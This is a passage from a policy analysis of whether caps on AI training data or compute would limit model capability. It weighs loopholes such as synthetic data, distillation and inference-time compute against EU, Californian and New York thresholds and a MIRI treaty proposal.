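If a data cap counts processed tokens, D, the developer can't make up for the cut by repeating text, and the first row of the table for a tenfold data cut applies. If it counts unique tokens, U, repeated text doesn't count toward the cap. Under the constant-R* law, counting unique rather than processed tokens reduces the effect of a tenfold data cut, with ten times the compute, from 24% to 2%.

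Generated text could also weaken a cap on data. A cap on human text could reasonably exempt a developer's paraphrases of its own corpus. But Yu and Xiong's generated documents let a model match the benchmark accuracy of a run with 26 times as much text, using only 1.2 times the compute. If text from outside models is also exempt, the cap would hardly limit the information a developer can use. A data cap would also need a rule for developers who start from someone else's finished model instead of random parameters.

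The main gap in a compute cap is the compute used to produce training data. A rule that left this out, as Qin and colleagues did in their totals, would let a developer move work from the training run to preparing the text. EU law has a compute threshold rather than a cap, but its counting rule covers part of this gap. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

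A cap on compute also needs a rule for counting the teacher's training in distillation. In the earlier example, with Chinchilla as the teacher, counting only the student's training and the teacher's answers would record about 4% of the total compute. Counting the teacher's full training for every student would count the same operations many times. A regulator could instead ban distillation from models above the cap, but outsiders can't easily tell where a developer got its text.

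A compute cap also needs a defined unit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, though developers now do most training in 16 or 8 bits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing under the cap by switching to less precise arithmetic.

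Their draft also covers several ways of splitting a run. Its definition of a "training run" includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and searches over settings if they update a model's parameters. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. That allows about 170 billion tokens of training for a model with 100 billion parameters. The definition is less clear about ensembles, in which each member could stay below the limit while the whole system exceeded it. It also doesn't clearly include the compute that a finished model uses to write training text for another.

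### Compute used after training

A developer can also use more compute after training, by having the finished model write out more reasoning or make several attempts at each question. This is called inference compute, and a cap on training compute usually doesn't limit it.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that using 10 to 100 times more inference compute can cut training compute by a factor of about 10. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their caution that the rate varies too much between techniques and subjects for a precise general figure. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) restates this estimate as ten times the inference compute being worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

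A newer comparison, in Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), groups recent models by training compute and compares how many tokens each group needed to reach the same benchmark score. To reach 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 10^1.4, or about 25, but these two counts differ by a factor of only 14. The ratio in inference compute is probably lower, because models with less training compute are usually smaller and use fewer operations per token. If both groups were compute-optimal, it would be between 4 and 5. The comparison is rough because the groups contain models from different dates and developers, but it suggests that the older estimate isn't too optimistic about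 inference.

The saving in training happens once, while the extra inference compute is needed for every answer. Suppose a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP uses 10,000 tokens per answer, and a developer replaces it with one trained on a tenth of the compute. By the rule of thumb, the extra inference would use up the saved training compute after between 16 million and 170 million answers. A company serving the public would pass that number quickly, but a developer with a few hundred important problems never would. A training cap is therefore weakest against developers who need high ability on a small number of tasks.

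Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. That would undermine a cap at 10²⁴ almost completely. But it requires inference compute to keep making up for training compute across a thousandfold gap, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes the trade as working only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off in every period, and models with more training compute score higher at any given number of tokens. Ord also expects plateaus, but notes that companies are finding ways to push them back. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

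The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which had nine times the training compute of the smaller model. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench, which tests how well models use tools, the smaller one gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. This suggests that inference replaces training less well on hard tasks, contrary to Ruiloba Portilla's conclusion that it does so best on hard, long ones. If the comparison is representative, a cap would most limit the abilities that worry its supporters.

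Reinforcement learning may be easier to replace with inference than pre-training is. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's published charts, that a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in inference would make up for a hundredfold cut in reinforcement learning. The article rightly questions this estimate, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the slopes are based on very few points.

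### Whether loss tracks what the cap is meant to limit

The fourth premise is about the purpose of the cap. If the cap is meant to limit general ability, loss is a reasonable measure, at least for the small models that Qin and colleagues tested. If it is meant to keep models from learning one dangerous subject, the average exchange rates are almost irrelevant, because a model can regain its average loss without learning the missing subject. So the objection is weakest against a cap on particular data, even one too mild to affect average loss.

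Supporters of compute caps have a similar difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out, in explaining its choice of limits, that a loss figure means nothing until someone connects it to a real-world ability. It also notes that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both are improving quickly. The 51% therefore measures how much worse a model would predict text after a tenfold cut in compute, not whether the model would still be dangerous.

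### Thresholds in law and proposed ceilings

Current laws mostly use compute to decide who has duties. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider must then assess risks and ensure cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and the European Commission can revise the threshold. The broader category of general-purpose models has a lower threshold, which the Commission's *General FAQ* calls indicative and not "an absolute rule". Developers may exceed either threshold if they meet the obligations.

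California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, together with revenue, to decide which developers must meet its transparency requirements. New York's RAISE Act also imposes duties rather than a ceiling. A developer who stays under the threshold by using more inference or better data avoids the duties, but the law would not have blocked the model anyway. The EU's rules for counting compute therefore matter even without a cap. Ord notes that inference used during training counts towards the EU total, but that oversight begins only when the developer places the model on the market.

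The European Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), require a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training content, but neither requirement limits the number of tokens. Copyright can still make text unavailable or expensive. According to court documents cited by Ord, Meta used LibGen, a collection of pirated books, because it couldn't match GPT-4 without it. Ord also cites a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. These limits depend on who owns the text, so a developer with enough money can buy more of it.

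The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same numbers. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett published a version in July 2026, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist.

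The ceiling is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. Some existing models used more compute than this, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run at the ceiling would use a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. If the single-pass law held over that range, the resulting model would have about 3.5 times the reducible loss of the larger run, before any gains from better methods, better text or more inference.

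The treaty wording in *Article IV*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would let two thirds of the executive council make exceptions for larger runs, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report its training code and give inspectors supervised access to all the data. The run would count as approved after 30 days unless the inspectors responded or asked for more time. The text sets no limit on the amount of data.

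### Why proposals limit compute

One reason to limit compute is that a regulator can measure it before a model exists. MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can test those until after training, which may be too late. Scher and colleagues also argue that compute limits are practical to enforce because AI chips are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Text has none of these features, and anyone can copy a corpus onto ordinary disks.

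Enforcement aside, the worked examples show that under the scaling laws fitted so far, extra compute can replace a good deal of missing text, but more ordinary text can't make up for even a small cut in compute. A mild compute cap therefore raises loss, while a mild data cap has almost no effect on it.

But large runs are easier to detect than small ones. The proposal would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably, but answers that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure assumes the chips always run at their full theoretical speed. At a more realistic 40%, they would need about five years. A developer could still hide a larger cluster, or several small ones. Moving work from training to inference also makes monitoring harder because, as Ord notes, inference doesn't need one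 large data centre.

### Better methods and better data

A fixed compute cap becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability level falls threefold a year, and MIRI's newer data suggest that it falls faster. At threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match today's 10²⁵ FLOP runs after about two years and today's 10²⁷ FLOP runs after a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

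This is a stronger objection to a compute cap than the one about buying more text, and Scher and colleagues accept it. They write that limiting only one of scale and algorithms would let AI improve "through the other", so the agreement they propose would restrict research as well as compute. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, and the methods they have in mind include ways of selecting and generating data. Inspectors could look for forbidden methods in the training code.

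Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so monitoring them would be possible. But they call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, and a new method is much easier to hide than a data centre. The alternative is to lower the cap every year as methods improve, which at the estimated rate of progress means a tenfold cut about every two years. The cap would eventually reach the scale of ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and don't think anyone should.
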